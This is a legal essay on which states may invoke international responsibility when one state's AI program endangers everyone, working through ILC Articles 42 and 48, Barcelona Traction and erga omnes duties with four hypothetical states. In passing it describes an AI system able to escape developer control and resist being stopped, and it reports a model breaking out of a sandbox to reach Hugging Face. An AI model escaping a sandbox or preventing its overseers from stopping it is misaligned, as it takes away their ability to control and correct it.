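# Which states are legally injured when a foreign AI program endangers everyone, and who can invoke the breach

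## Which states can complain when one state breaks international law

State responsibility is the branch of international law that covers which conduct a state must answer for, what the state must do after breaking an obligation, and which other states may hold it to account. The central text is *Draft articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts, with commentaries* (2001), a set of 59 articles by the International Law Commission, a body of legal experts elected by the UN General Assembly. The articles are not a treaty, but international courts treat much of the text as a statement of customary law, which arises from what states generally do in the belief that the law requires it.

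Lawyers long treated a breach of international law as a matter between two states. The Italian jurist Dionisio Anzilotti, for example, described a relationship between the wrongdoer, which owes reparation, and the wronged state, which has a right to demand it. In 2001 the International Law Commission noted growing recognition that some wrongful acts concern many states, or even the international community as a whole. An AI program that endangers the whole world would seem to fall into this newer category, but it is much less clear which states could act on the breach.

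Suppose a factory discharges poison into a river that carries it to one neighbouring country, where fish die and towns lose their drinking water. That country clearly has a complaint. Now suppose a laboratory in the same country as the factory runs an experiment that might cause a disaster, and that the disaster would strike all the other states, about 190 of them, in much the same way. No state's position stands out from the rest, and nothing has happened to any of them so far. One could easily conclude that they may all complain, or that none may, because the experiment has wronged no state in particular. The second conclusion would mean that a state need not answer for endangering the whole planet, even though it must answer for poisoning one river.

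Officials now describe the risks of advanced AI as risks to everyone. Opening a summit on AI safety in Barbados on 23 November 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres said that solutions "must be as borderless as the risks we face", according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026). A week later the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, spoke of AI systems that could build themselves without human control and warned that "the world is approaching a dangerous tipping point", according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). Such statements create no legal duties, but they show that governments have in mind a danger with no particular victim, which is the kind that a law built around pairs of states handles worst.

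### What makes an act wrongful

The central concept in this law is the internationally wrongful act. Under Article 2, this is an act or omission that is attributable to a state, meaning that it counts as the state's own conduct, and that breaches one of that state's international obligations. The International Law Commission noted that claims based on omissions are at least as numerous as those based on positive acts. In the *Corfu Channel* case of 1949, for example, the International Court of Justice held Albania responsible because it knew, or must have known, that there were mines in its waters and did not warn other states.

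The definition does not include damage. The Commission declined to adopt, as a general rule, some lawyers' view that a state is responsible only if its breach harms another state. Its example was a treaty under which each party promises to enact a uniform law. A party that fails to enact the law is in breach, and no other party has to show a loss.

This only partly helps a state that wants to complain about a risk, because some obligations do depend on an event. Under Article 14 of the Centre for International Law's *2001 Articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001), a state breaches a duty to prevent an event when the event occurs. A state that has promised that no dangerous AI system will get out of its laboratories breaks the promise when one gets out, while a state that has promised to inspect the laboratories breaks the promise by not inspecting them,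 whatever happens afterwards. In the Commission's view, whether a breach requires an event depends on how each obligation is worded and interpreted.

A state's lack of bad intent does not excuse a breach unless the particular obligation makes intent relevant. Nor can a state defend its conduct as legal at home, because under Article 3 only international law determines whether an act is internationally wrongful. For example, a government could not answer a foreign complaint by pointing out that its own statutes allowed a company to build whatever it liked.

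The articles contain only what lawyers call secondary rules, which determine what follows when a state breaches an obligation. The Commission did not set out to write down the primary rules, which impose the obligations themselves. "Do not let your factories poison your neighbour's river" is a primary rule. Roberto Ago, the Italian jurist who gave the project its structure, insisted that defining a rule is different from determining whether a state has violated it and with what consequences. Under the articles, the responsible state must, among other things, stop the wrongful act if it is still going on and make reparation for any injury. States can also write special consequences into a treaty, which then replace the general ones.

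For AI, the gap is mostly in the primary rules, which set out what states must do. In September 2026, 22 leaders from 20 countries and the European Commission declared in *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) that AI "must be developed and used in line with international law", but they did not name a rule that a dangerous AI program would break. The secondary rules, which govern the consequences of a breach, are separate, so one can assume that such a rule exists and ask who could act on its breach.

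This separation is limited, however, because which states may complain about a breach depends on to whom the obligation was owed, and the primary rule determines that. A promise to one neighbour, a promise to the other parties to a treaty and a duty to the whole international community can all forbid the same conduct but give rights to different states. Assuming a breach is therefore of little use without also specifying which duty the state has broken.

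### When a company builds the system

Most of the organizations building the most capable AI systems are companies, and international law does not normally treat a company's conduct as the conduct of the state where it operates. Under the general rule stated by the International Law Commission, a state is responsible for the conduct of its organs of government and of others who act under the direction, instigation or control of those organs. The Commission explained that this rule limits responsibility to conduct that involves the state as an organization, and recognizes that private persons act on their own account.

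The rule has exceptions. Under Article 5, a company's conduct counts as the state's if the law has given the company governmental powers and it is using them. Under Article 8, the conduct also counts if the company is in fact acting on the state's instructions or under its direction or control. Under Article 11, it counts if the state later acknowledges and adopts it as its own. A laboratory that trains a military system on the orders of a defence ministry might well fall under Article 8 for that work. Article 8 would not cover a laboratory that trains a commercial model with its investors' money, and a public subsidy alone would probably not change that.

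The more usual charge against a state is that it failed to control the company. A case from 1923 shows how this works. Assassins in Greek territory killed the chairman and several members of an international commission marking the border between Greece and Albania. The League of Nations asked a group of jurists when a state is responsible for such a crime. They replied that it is responsible only if it has neglected to take all reasonable measures to prevent the crime and to pursue, arrest and try the criminal. The International Law Commission illustrated the same idea with an embassy. A host state is not responsible for the act of private individuals who storm an embassy, but it is responsible if it fails to take all necessary steps to protect the building or regain control of it.

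For a dangerous AI program, the wrongful act would be an omission by the legislature, the ministries or the regulators, all of which are organs of the state. Lawyers most often have in mind the duty to prevent transboundary harm, a duty under customary law to use due diligence so that activities under a state's control do not cause significant harm beyond its borders. Due diligence means the care reasonably expected of a government in the circumstances, so an accident does not by itself prove a breach. A state could inspect its laboratories seriously and still lose control of a system without having broken any rule. Lawyers disagree about whether a state that inspects nothing, but has so far caused no harm, is already in breach or would be only once harm occurred.

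The Next Web's *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI* (2026) notes that it is also unsettled who is liable when an autonomous system acts on its own. A claim that a state failed to regulate avoids part of that difficulty because it concerns what officials did or neglected to do before the system acted. Nobody has to decide whether the system's behaviour legally counts as the company's own.

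None of this makes the company itself answerable to foreign governments. Guterres told the UN Security Council on 24 November 2026 that accountability must also reach the companies that build AI systems, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). The law of state responsibility does not provide that accountability, because the Commission deliberately left the responsibility of companies and other non-state bodies out of its articles. Anyone who wants money from the company would ordinarily have to rely on national law and courts.

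### Breach, invocation and jurisdiction

People discussing international disputes often treat three separate questions as one: whether a state has broken the law, which other states may act on the breach, and whether any court can hear the case.

Article 2 governs breach, and its test is the same whether a state owed the obligation to one neighbour or to the whole world. The International Law Commission called the issue of which states may invoke responsibility "a separate question" and dealt with it in a different part of the articles. Invoking responsibility means taking a formal step to hold a state responsible, such as presenting a claim or starting a case. A protest alone is not enough, and any government may criticize another without showing that it has a right to claim anything. Articles 42 and 48 set the tests for invocation and distinguish states injured by a breach from other states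 with a legal interest in the obligation.

The International Court of Justice, the UN's main court, has jurisdiction (the power to hear a case) over a dispute between states only if both have consented. They can consent through a special agreement, a treaty clause, or a general declaration made in advance. The United States ended its general declaration in the 1980s and China has none in force, so a case against either of these leading AI countries would need a treaty clause or that country's agreement.

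A state may be entitled to invoke a breach even if no court has jurisdiction to hear its claim. It can still present the claim through diplomatic channels, demand that the conduct stop, and in some circumstances take countermeasures, which are non-forcible acts that would otherwise be unlawful, used to pressure the wrongdoer to comply. A court may also have jurisdiction over both states but find that the claimant lacks standing, meaning that it is not entitled to bring that particular claim. If a court dismisses a case for lack of jurisdiction, it has not ruled that the respondent acted lawfully, although the respondent's government will often present the dismissal that way.

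### Four states and one AI program

This example involves four imaginary states. State A hosts a company building an AI system that could escape control, meaning it might act outside the limits its developers set and prevent them from stopping it. In the example, A has breached a duty by failing to regulate the company, although it is contested whether international law now imposes any such duty.

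In State B, an earlier system from the same program has already done damage. This is plausible. In July 2026, according to The Next Web, OpenAI confirmed that one of its models had broken out of a sandbox, an isolated testing environment, and had reached Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Both companies are based in the United States, but if the model had broken into a foreign bank instead, the bank's home state would have been in roughly the same position as State B. At the Barbados summit, an interviewer asked the country's prime minister, Mia Mottley, whether an AI laboratory should pay if one of its agents hacked a Barbadian bank. She said that it should, according to allAfrica. She was talking about payment by the company. To claim against the company's home state, Barbados would also have to show that the state had broken an obligation of its own.

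State C is A's rival and also has an AI program. C has suffered no damage, and the system in A threatens C as much as anyone else. But C would have to give something up to obey a rule that restrained both programs, so it has a particular reason to care whether A obeys it. C's position is also awkward, since A can reply that C is taking the same risks.

State D is small, has no AI program and has suffered no damage. Many real states are like it. Guterres said in Barbados that 111 of the countries at the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in July 2026, had never taken part in a discussion on AI before, and Mottley complained that small states often have no say in the rules that affect them. If A's system escaped, D could lose as much as any larger country, and it has the fewest other ways to influence A. B has the most straightforward claim of the three. C and D can point only to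 a danger they share with everyone, and whether that is enough depends on which duty A has broken and to whom A owed it.

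## Articles 42 and 48: injured states and other states with a legal interest

A state whose only complaint is a danger it shares with everyone else must qualify under Article 42 or Article 48 to bring a claim, unless a treaty gives it a separate right. Article 42 defines the injured state, which may claim on its own behalf and use every remedy in the International Law Commission's text, including countermeasures. Article 48 allows non-injured states to claim because they share an interest in the obligation, but gives them fewer remedies.

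Some treaties specify who may complain of a breach, and under Article 55 such a rule can displace the Commission's general ones. For example, Article 33 of the European Convention on Human Rights allows any party to bring a case against another, whether or not its own citizens are among the victims. Articles 42 and 48 matter most where the states that made a rule did not say who could enforce it.

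### Three ways to be an injured state

The simplest case under Article 42 is an obligation that one state owes to another individually. Treaties between two countries and binding promises from one government to another create such obligations, and parts of a treaty with many parties can too. Nearly every state belongs to the Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations, but a host government owes the protection of a particular embassy to the country that sent the diplomats. When Iran took part in detaining American diplomats in Tehran in 1979, the injured state was the United States, even though the International Court of Justice drew the whole international community's attention to the harm such events could do. The Commission also mentioned the rules on using international rivers, which may create obligations between one riverside state and another. If a factory poisoned a river, the country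 downstream would probably be injured on this basis.

States owe other obligations to a group of states or to the international community. The Commission called these collective obligations. A breach of one injures a particular state only if the breach meets a further condition.

A state can qualify as injured under Article 42 if the breach specially affects it. The Commission's example was pollution of the high seas, the waters beyond any country's jurisdiction, in breach of Article 194 of the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea. All the parties to that convention have an interest in clean oceans, but the injured states would be the one or two where toxic residue washed up on the beaches or coastal fisheries had to close. The Commission did not say how serious the effect must be, since it thought this would depend on the purpose of the obligation and the facts of each case. But it did require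 the effect to set the state apart from most of the other states to which the wrongdoer owed the obligation.

The test compares states with one another, so the amount of harm alone does not decide whether a state is specially affected. A small oil slick on one country's beach could make that country specially affected, whereas a poison that spread evenly through every ocean might not specially affect anyone. Likewise, an AI system that exposed all countries to the same danger might not specially affect any of them. A single breach can specially affect several states, but the more of them there are, and the more alike their positions, the harder it is to say that any of them stands out.

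Under the other condition, in Article 42(b)(ii), a breach injures every other state to which the wrongdoer owed the obligation, whether or not that state is specially affected. The breach must be such as "radically to change the position of all the other States" as regards performing the obligation in future. Such obligations are called interdependent because each party performs only on the basis that all the others do.

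The standard example is a disarmament treaty. A country that has scrapped its missiles because its neighbours promised to scrap theirs is in a much worse position if one neighbour secretly keeps some, even if nobody ever fires one. The Commission also gave the example of the Antarctic Treaty of 1959, which bars new claims to territory while it is in force. If a party claimed an unclaimed part of Antarctica, all the other parties would be injured. Without having to prove a loss, they could demand that it stop, annul the claim and give assurances that it would not repeat the breach. The Commission accepted that a breach of this kind might affect all the parties equally and cause none of them any quantifiable damage.

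Interdependence is therefore the only basis on which states in identical positions can all be injured by the breach of a collective obligation.

### Why the Commission kept interdependent obligations narrow

The Commission modelled Article 42 on Article 60 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969), which governs when a party may end or suspend a treaty because another party has broken it. When one party seriously breaches a treaty with many parties, another party may suspend it on its own only if that party is specially affected or if the treaty is one in which such a breach radically changes every party's position.

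Article 60 lets parties escape from a treaty only for a material breach, while Article 42 lets them hold the wrongdoer responsible for any breach. Often the other parties don't want to escape. If one party to a disarmament treaty cheats, for example, the others may be better off making it disarm than rearming themselves.

The idea of an interdependent treaty goes back to the British lawyer Gerald Fitzmaurice, who reported to the Commission on the law of treaties in the 1950s. He gave disarmament treaties as an example. A government that has given up its missiles may lose a great deal if another party breaks the treaty. Fitzmaurice distinguished these treaties from what he called integral treaties, whose force does not depend on what the other parties do. Human rights treaties are the usual example, because a government that has promised not to torture prisoners must keep its promise even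 if another government breaks the same one, and it loses nothing by doing so.

Lawyers later used the word "integral" for both kinds of obligation, and the Commission suggested that "interdependent" might be clearer. It noted that states do not owe the usual human rights or environmental obligations on an "all or nothing" basis. An obligation is interdependent if the other states cannot reasonably go on performing it after one of them has broken it, so a danger that reaches everyone is not enough by itself.

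The Commission said that this part of Article 42 should be narrow. It expected interdependent obligations to arise mostly under treaties that set up particular regimes, and noted that even under such a treaty, a breach may not affect the other parties' performance. For example, if a party to a disarmament treaty files a routine report a month late, it has breached the treaty, but the other parties can go on disarming as before.

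Another reason for caution is that once a breach qualifies, every other party is injured without having to show any effect on itself, and under Article 46 each may act separately. If the test were loose, a late report under a treaty with 190 parties could entitle 189 governments to consider countermeasures.

### Non-injured states under Article 48

Article 48 allows a state to act for a common interest even though the breach has not injured it. It applies to two kinds of obligation.

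Under Article 48(1)(a), the wrongdoer must have owed the obligation to a group that includes the claimant, and the obligation must exist to protect a collective interest of that group. Lawyers call this an obligation *erga omnes partes* ("towards all the parties"), although the Commission accepted that such obligations could also come from customary law. It gave the examples of a regional treaty banning nuclear weapons and a regional system for protecting human rights. The group may also be acting for others, as when states agree on standards to protect a people without a state of its own. But the main purpose must be to protect a common interest beyond the individual interests of each state, so a treaty that works as a set of bilateral exchanges would not qualify.

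Paragraph 1(b) covers obligations owed to the international community as a whole, known as obligations *erga omnes*. Every state belongs to that community, so the claimant need not meet any further condition. The Commission took the idea from a 1970 judgment in which the International Court of Justice gave examples such as the bans on aggression and genocide. The Commission declined to draw up its own list because it thought a list would go beyond its task of codifying secondary rules and would soon be out of date. The text of Article 48 therefore cannot settle whether a state owes the whole world a duty to control a dangerous technology.

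States may act under Article 48 separately or alongside an injured state. After pollution of the high seas, a country with ruined beaches could claim under Article 42 while a landlocked party to the same convention claimed under Article 48.

Something similar happened in the first case between states decided by the Permanent Court of International Justice, the predecessor of the International Court of Justice. In 1921 Germany refused to let the *Wimbledon*, a steamship chartered by a French company, pass through the Kiel Canal. Britain, France, Italy and Japan all sued. Japan had no economic interest in the voyage and asked only for a declaration of the legal position. France, whose company had borne the loss, claimed damages and won.

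The *Wimbledon* case illustrates the two roles well, but it is weaker evidence that any state may sue for a common interest, because the Treaty of Versailles expressly allowed "any interested Power" to bring a case about the canal. The court also noted that all four countries had fleets and merchant ships, so each had some practical reason to want the canal open.

### What each kind of state may demand

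The two articles lead to different remedies, and the Commission described the list in Article 48 as exhaustive.

| Remedy | Injured state (Article 42) | Non-injured state (Article 48) |
|---|---|---|
| Cessation of a continuing breach | Yes | Yes |
| Assurances and guarantees of non-repetition | Yes, if circumstances require them | Yes, if circumstances require them |
| Reparation for itself | Yes | No |
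| Reparation for others | No, each injured state claims for its own injury | Yes, for the injured state or the beneficiaries of the obligation |
| Countermeasures | Yes, within limits | Unsettled, because Article 54 leaves the question open |

A state in danger that has not yet suffered any loss can claim little reparation for itself. It mainly wants the dangerous conduct to stop, and it can demand that under either article. For such a state, the main practical advantage of counting as an injured state is the right to take countermeasures.

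The most experimental part of Article 48 allows a state to claim reparation on behalf of others. The Commission acknowledged that this involved "a measure of progressive development", meaning that it was partly proposing new law. It argued that some breaches injure no state individually, and that some state should still be able to demand reparation for them, especially restitution (restoring the situation that existed before the breach).

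A non-injured state that asks for reparation may have to prove that it is acting in the interest of the injured party. This is fairly easy if the injured party is another state, because that state's government can speak for it. The Commission conceded that other cases might present greater difficulties, which its articles could not solve. A claim on behalf of everyone put at risk by a dangerous experiment would surely be one of these harder cases, since no government can speak for all those people.

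Both kinds of claimant must notify the responsible state of the claim, though not necessarily in writing. In Nauru's case against Australia over phosphate mining on the island, the International Court of Justice took account of press reports that Nauru's new president had raised the matter in an independence day speech. If the claim concerns harm to private persons, either claimant may also have to satisfy rules about those persons' nationality and show that they first tried the local courts.

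A state can lose its right to bring a claim by waiving it or letting it lapse. If every injured state validly waives or settles its claim, reparation may be ruled out altogether. A non-injured state's decision to drop the matter does not affect any other state. But an injured state cannot on its own release the wrongdoer from continuing obligations to a larger group. Suppose State A failed to regulate its AI company and paid State B for the damage done by an earlier system. States C and D could still demand that A regulate the company, provided that A owed the duty to them as well.

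Some lawyers doubt that Article 48 reflects existing law. Fernandez (2025), in *Revisiting the Concepts of Rights, Obligations, and Injury*, criticizes the two-tier scheme as too broad and open to abuse. He argues that states have relied on a common interest when suing but that the International Court of Justice has not recognized Article 48, so he considers it *lex ferenda*, or law as someone would like it to be. James Crawford, who guided the articles through their final stages, accepted that the Commission had based Article 48 more on general reasoning than on established practice.

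The objection about Article 48's legal status has weakened. In 2011 a chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea cited the article when it said that each party to the Law of the Sea Convention might be able to claim compensation for damage to the environment of the high seas or the deep seabed. The International Court of Justice later allowed non-injured states to sue, at first without mentioning the article. *Erga omnes and erga omnes partes obligations* (Jackson and Paddeu, 2026) describes how the court confirmed in its 2025 climate opinion that states owe certain climate obligations to the whole international community. In the same opinion, the court adopted the Article 48 remedies.

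### The 1996 draft, in which every state was injured

The Commission took a simpler approach in the draft it adopted on first reading in 1996, which classed some especially grave breaches as "international crimes" by states. These were breaches of obligations "essential for the protection of fundamental interests of the international community". Such a crime injured "all other States", so a state that had suffered no damage would have been as much an injured state as the direct victim. One of the draft's examples was massive pollution of the atmosphere or the seas, so the Commission was already considering harm that was not specific to any one country.

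Many governments disliked the word "crime" because it suggested that states could be punished, although no court could try a state for a crime and international criminal tribunals tried individuals. Treating all states as injured was also a problem. When Iraq invaded Kuwait in 1990, for example, every government had reason to object, but it would be odd to say that a country on another continent was injured in the same sense as Kuwait. The draft would have let both use the remedies of an injured state, including countermeasures.

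*Identification and legal consequences of obligations erga omnes in international law* (Masahiko Asada, 2025) traces how the International Law Commission replaced the concept of an international crime. In 2000 the Commission changed it to a serious breach of an obligation owed to the international community as a whole. In 2001 it changed this to a serious breach of a peremptory norm, a rule so fundamental that states cannot agree to set it aside, such as the ban on genocide. Articles 40 and 41 now deal with such breaches and require all other states not to recognize the resulting situation as lawful or help maintain it.

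The definition of an injured state became narrower, and Article 48 now covers states that act only for a common interest. These states can still demand that a breach stop, but they can no longer claim reparation for themselves and no longer have a clear right to take countermeasures.

### Where the two articles overlap

The line between the two articles is not always clear, because the Commission used nuclear-free-zone treaties as an example under both. It listed them in its commentary on Article 42 among the treaties whose breach can injure every other party, but in its commentary on Article 48 it listed a regional treaty of the same kind among those that non-injured states may enforce. If one party to such a treaty builds a nuclear bomb, it is not obvious whether the others are injured states or only states with a common interest.

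Asada, a Japanese member of the Commission, reports that scholars disagree about whether a disarmament obligation can be both interdependent and owed *erga omnes*. Yuji Iwasawa, now president of the International Court of Justice, has suggested in a textbook that the commentary is wrong because Articles 42 and 48 concern different kinds of obligation. Others, including Asada, reply that a disarmament obligation can be both. Crawford took much the same view in 2000, when he told the Commission that interdependent obligations were a subcategory of obligations *erga omnes partes*. He thought that breaching an interdependent obligation undermined the other parties' position so badly that each of them should count as individually injured.

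The wording of Article 42 supports Crawford's view and suggests a way to reconcile the two lists. The breach itself must radically change the other states' position, and a party can break the same treaty in more or less serious ways. If a party to a nuclear-free-zone treaty builds a bomb, the others are probably all injured. If it delays an inspection by a week, they may be able to complain only under Article 48. But much then depends on how serious a breach is, which states can dispute, and the answer may decide whether a hundred governments can take countermeasures or none clearly can.

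In *The elusiveness of 'interdependent obligations' and the invocation of responsibility*, Priya Urs (2024) notes that since 2001 lawyers have paid increasing attention to individual states enforcing obligations they share with many others. Asada cites Urs and argues that the Commission needs to clarify how interdependent obligations relate to obligations *erga omnes*. He also points out that "injured" and "specially affected" may not mean the same thing, since the breach of an interdependent obligation can injure states that it does not specially affect.

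Asada made these points in a formal proposal that the Commission study obligations *erga omnes*. He wanted it to develop criteria for identifying them, because a list limited to the examples courts have already recognized could give the false impression that there were no others. He argued that the uncertainty causes practical problems, since a government may not find out that any state can sue it over a particular obligation until one sues.

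Several of his questions concern claims by more than one state. If the injured state decides not to act, perhaps because it depends on the wrongdoer for trade or protection, it is unclear whether other states may act in its place. It is also unclear whether they may act after the injured state has obtained a satisfactory remedy. Where no state is injured, one state might ask only for the breach to stop, and another might then start a second case to ask for reparation. Neither Article 48 nor its commentary makes clear what a non-injured state would have to do with any compensation it won. Mario Oyarzabal (2026), another member of the Commission, also said in July 2026 that breaches of obligations *erga omnes* raise their own questions about compensation.

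Asada recommended leaving countermeasures by non-injured states out of the study, because state practice was controversial and the question was becoming more political. The study would therefore not settle the biggest practical difference between Articles 42 and 48.

On 30 July 2026 the International Law Commission added the topic to its programme of work and appointed Asada as Special Rapporteur, the member who prepares reports for the others to debate (International Law Commission, 2026). The Commission's next session begins on 26 April 2027, so it is unlikely to adopt even a provisional text before then (International Law Commission, *Seventy-seventh Session (2026)*, 2026).

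## Barcelona Traction (1970): duties owed to every state

Article 48 lets any state invoke the breach of a duty owed to the international community as a whole. The International Court of Justice first described such duties in 1970, in a case about a Canadian electricity company. Its description is easier to understand in light of a 1966 decision, in which the court refused to let two African states sue in the public interest.

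### South West Africa: no right to sue for the public

South West Africa, now Namibia, was a German colony until the First World War. In 1920 the League of Nations placed it under South African administration through a mandate, which required South Africa to treat the well-being of the inhabitants as "a sacred trust of civilization". South Africa extended apartheid, its system of racial segregation, to the territory. Ethiopia and Liberia, both former members of the League, sued in 1960. They complained about the treatment of the territory's inhabitants, not about any loss of their own.

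In 1962 the International Court of Justice found that it had jurisdiction, because a clause in the mandate allowed disputes between South Africa and other League members to go to court. But in *South West Africa (Ethiopia v. South Africa)* (1966), it dismissed the case, holding that the two countries that brought it had no legal right or interest in its subject matter. The judges split seven to seven, and the president, Percy Spender of Australia, broke the tie with his casting vote.

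The Court distinguished two groups of provisions in the mandates. Some gave League members benefits of their own, such as commercial rights, which each member could claim for itself. Others governed how the administering state treated the inhabitants, and the Court held that South Africa had owed these duties only to the League as an institution. South Africa had to send annual reports to the League's Council. A member with concerns about a report could raise them in the Council or the Assembly, but could not call South Africa to account on its own. The Court thought that allowing this would have created 40 or 50 independent supervisors with different views of what the mandate required.

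Ethiopia and Liberia argued that somebody had to be able to enforce the trust. The League no longer existed, and even while it did, South Africa could use its vote to block a Council decision about its own mandate. The Court replied that it could not invent a right to fill an unwelcome gap. It thought the two countries were asking for an *actio popularis*, a right of any member of a community to sue to vindicate a public interest. It said that some national legal systems might have such a right but that "it is not known to international law as it stands at present".

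The decision was narrower than that remark suggests. The Court left open whether a state could have a legal right to complain without any material loss, but required such rights to be "clearly vested" in the claimant by "some text or instrument, or rule of law". Ethiopia and Liberia lost because the Court found no such rule, not because they had suffered no damage. On the same reasoning, a state complaining about a danger it shared with everyone would need to point to a rule giving it the right to complain, however strong its moral case.

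The judgment drew "considerable comment and criticism throughout the world", according to the International Commission of Jurists' *South West Africa* (1966). In proceedings published by AALCO, Pakistan's delegate to a committee of Asian and African governments said that his government and people were "thoroughly disappointed", though he had not yet read the full text. The Court had declined to act, but in October 1966 the UN General Assembly declared the mandate at an end.

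Zaręba (2025), in *The Evolution of the International Court of Justice's Approach to the Right*, ranks the judgment among the most contentious in the Court's history. He cites the scholar Christian Tams, who points out that neither country had asked for an *actio popularis*. They had relied on their own reading of the disputes clause in the mandate.

### Belgium's claim for the shareholders

The Barcelona Traction, Light and Power Company was a holding company registered in Toronto. When the Spanish Civil War broke out in 1936, its subsidiaries supplied most of Catalonia's electricity. The war interrupted interest payments on the company's bonds, and the Spanish authorities later refused it the foreign currency it needed to pay its sterling bondholders. In February 1948 three Spaniards who had recently acquired some of these sterling bonds asked a court in Reus to declare the company bankrupt,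 and the court did so three days later. The trustees in bankruptcy eventually cancelled the subsidiaries' shares held outside Spain, created new ones and sold them at auction in 1952 to a newly formed company.

As the International Court of Justice (1970) recounted, Canada protested to Spain for several years and then stopped. Belgium carried on because, it said, Belgians owned 88 per cent of the company's shares. It wanted Spain to pay 88 per cent of what the business had been worth, or about $78 million, plus interest and costs.

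The International Court of Justice (1970) rejected Belgium's claim by fifteen votes to one, without deciding whether Spain had treated the company unlawfully. It reasoned that a company is legally separate from its shareholders. If a government wrongs the company, the shareholders may lose money, but the right infringed is the company's. The Court held that a state is responsible for infringing a right, but not for affecting "a mere interest". Only Canada, as the company's home state, could bring a claim, and Belgium did not gain that right because Canada had not used it.

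The judges also feared the consequences of ruling in Belgium's favor. Shares in international companies are widely scattered and often change hands, so many governments could have brought claims over one bankruptcy. If Canada had settled with Spain, the shareholders' governments might have reopened the dispute because they thought the settlement too small.

### What the Court said about duties to all

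In paragraph 33, the Court drew what it called an essential distinction. A state that admits foreign investors owes duties to the investors' home states about how it treats those investors. A state also has obligations "towards the international community as a whole", which by their nature concern every state. Because of "the importance of the rights involved", the Court said, all states can be held to have a legal interest in protecting them. It called these obligations *erga omnes*.

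In paragraph 34, the Court said that such obligations derive from the outlawing of aggression and genocide, and from the rules on the basic rights of the human person, including protection from slavery and racial discrimination. These were only examples, so other obligations could also qualify.

The passage did not decide the case, since Belgium was not accusing Spain of aggression or slavery. The court used it to contrast duties owed to every state with duties about the treatment of foreign investors. Because the latter were not owed to everyone, Belgium had to prove that Spain had infringed one of Belgium's own rights, and it could not. Longobardo (2021), in *The Standing of Indirectly Injured States in the Litigation of Community Interests*, calls the passage an *obiter dictum*, a remark that a court does not need for its decision. Such remarks carry less authority than the grounds of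 a judgment, although this one became the basis of Article 48(1)(b).

Lawyers often read the passage as an answer to criticism of the Court's 1966 judgment in South West Africa. Neither paragraph mentions that case, but the Court's examples include racial discrimination, which Ethiopia and Liberia had complained about in it.

Zaręba reports that some scholars think the Court reversed its 1966 judgment, while others think it applied the same test as before. He takes a middle position, that a state still needs a legal interest but automatically has one when another state breaches a duty owed to all. This seems the best reading because it makes sense of both judgments. In 1966 the Court required a rule that gave the claimant a right, and in 1970 it identified a class of rules in which every state has an interest.

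But the Court did not say outright that any state could sue over these duties. Asada notes that a later judge of the Court, Xue Hanqin, has argued that the passage did not deal with standing at all.

### The importance of the rights involved

The only test in the passage is the importance of the rights that a duty protects, not the number of countries that a breach harms. A government that enslaved part of its own population would break a duty to every other country, even if it harmed none of them. A breach of a trade agreement might cost dozens of countries money without affecting any right that important.

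The Court did not explain how to measure importance, or whose rights count. Aggression violates the rights of a state, genocide those of a group, and slavery those of individuals. A duty to keep a dangerous AI system under control could pass the test if one regards it as protecting the lives of people everywhere. But the Court's examples were mostly bans on grave abuses, whereas State A's fault in the earlier example was carelessness about what a company might do. The 1970 passage does not settle whether a duty to take care belongs in the same class. The Court did not reach that issue until its 2025 climate opinion.

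Some lawyers put less weight on importance and more on the contrast with the treatment of investors. On their view, a state owes a duty to every state when the duty cannot be split into separate duties to each country. Spain could treat Canadian investors well and Belgian investors badly, but it could not refrain from genocide towards only one of those countries. A duty to contain a dangerous AI system would easily meet this test, because no government could contain the system for the benefit of only one neighbour. But aggression, the first of the Court's own examples, fails the test, because a state can attack one neighbour and remain at peace with the others. The Court's wording also favours the test of importance, which is the only reason it gave for the legal interest of all states.

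### Paragraph 91 and the protection of human rights

Later in the judgment, the Court seemed to take back part of what it had said. In paragraph 91 it observed that human rights include protection against denial of justice, meaning serious unfairness by a country's courts, which was much of what Belgium alleged. But it then said that worldwide human rights treaties did not give states the capacity to protect victims "irrespective of their nationality". It said states had so far solved that problem only regionally, for example through the European Convention on Human Rights. The Convention did not help Belgium because Spain was not then in the Council of Europe.

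Paragraph 34 therefore gives every state a legal interest in basic human rights, but under paragraph 91 a state apparently could not use the worldwide treaties to protect people who were not its citizens. The two paragraphs are especially hard to reconcile because the Court also said in paragraph 34 that instruments of "universal or quasi-universal character" conferred some of the rights of protection. Zaręba reports that paragraph 91 led some authors to doubt whether duties owed to all give every state standing.

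At least two readings would reduce the conflict. On the first, only a few basic rights, such as freedom from slavery, concern every state, while other human rights, such as fair treatment in court, do not. On the second, paragraph 91 describes only what the treaties of the time provided, not general international law. The Court's wording allows both readings, but the Court did not adopt either.

The objection was serious in 1970, but it is much weaker now because in 2012 the Court let Belgium sue Senegal under the UN Convention against Torture without having to show any special injury.

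### Peremptory norms and the two circles

Lawyers generally accept that all the duties given as examples in paragraph 34 also arise under peremptory norms, which states cannot set aside by agreement. The Court did not use that term in the passage, and a duty's peremptory status has a different legal effect from its being owed to every state. If two governments agreed by treaty to commit genocide together, the treaty would be void because the ban on genocide is peremptory. Other governments could demand that they stop because the duty to obey the ban is owed to every state.

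Lawyers often picture the duties that arise from peremptory norms as a circle inside a larger one, which contains every duty owed to the international community as a whole. On this view, every peremptory norm creates duties to all, but a state can also owe a duty to all under an ordinary rule, which states remain free to change by agreement.

Nobody seriously disputes the first half of this. The second half is controversial, and Asada sets out the positions. Antonio Cassese, an Italian jurist, held that duties owed to all and peremptory duties coincide exactly. Bruno Simma, a German scholar who later became a judge of the Court, wrote in 1994 that they need not coincide in theory, but that in practice it was hard to think of a duty to all that was not also peremptory. Linos-Alexander Sicilianos and others defend the view that the two categories do not coincide.

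In 2001, the International Law Commission found "at least substantial overlap" between peremptory norms and obligations *erga omnes*. In 2022 it went further, stating that all peremptory norms give rise to obligations *erga omnes*. But it also said it was "widely considered" that not all such obligations come from peremptory norms, citing as examples certain rules on areas that states treat as the common heritage of humankind, such as the deep seabed.

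This dispute matters for AI because nobody seriously argues that a duty to control AI systems is a peremptory norm. If Cassese were right, no state could owe such a duty to the whole world. States C and D, which have suffered no damage from A's program, would then have to rely on a treaty or some other obligation owed to a narrower group. If some duties owed to every state are not peremptory norms, a duty to control AI could be one of them without having the same rank as the ban on genocide.

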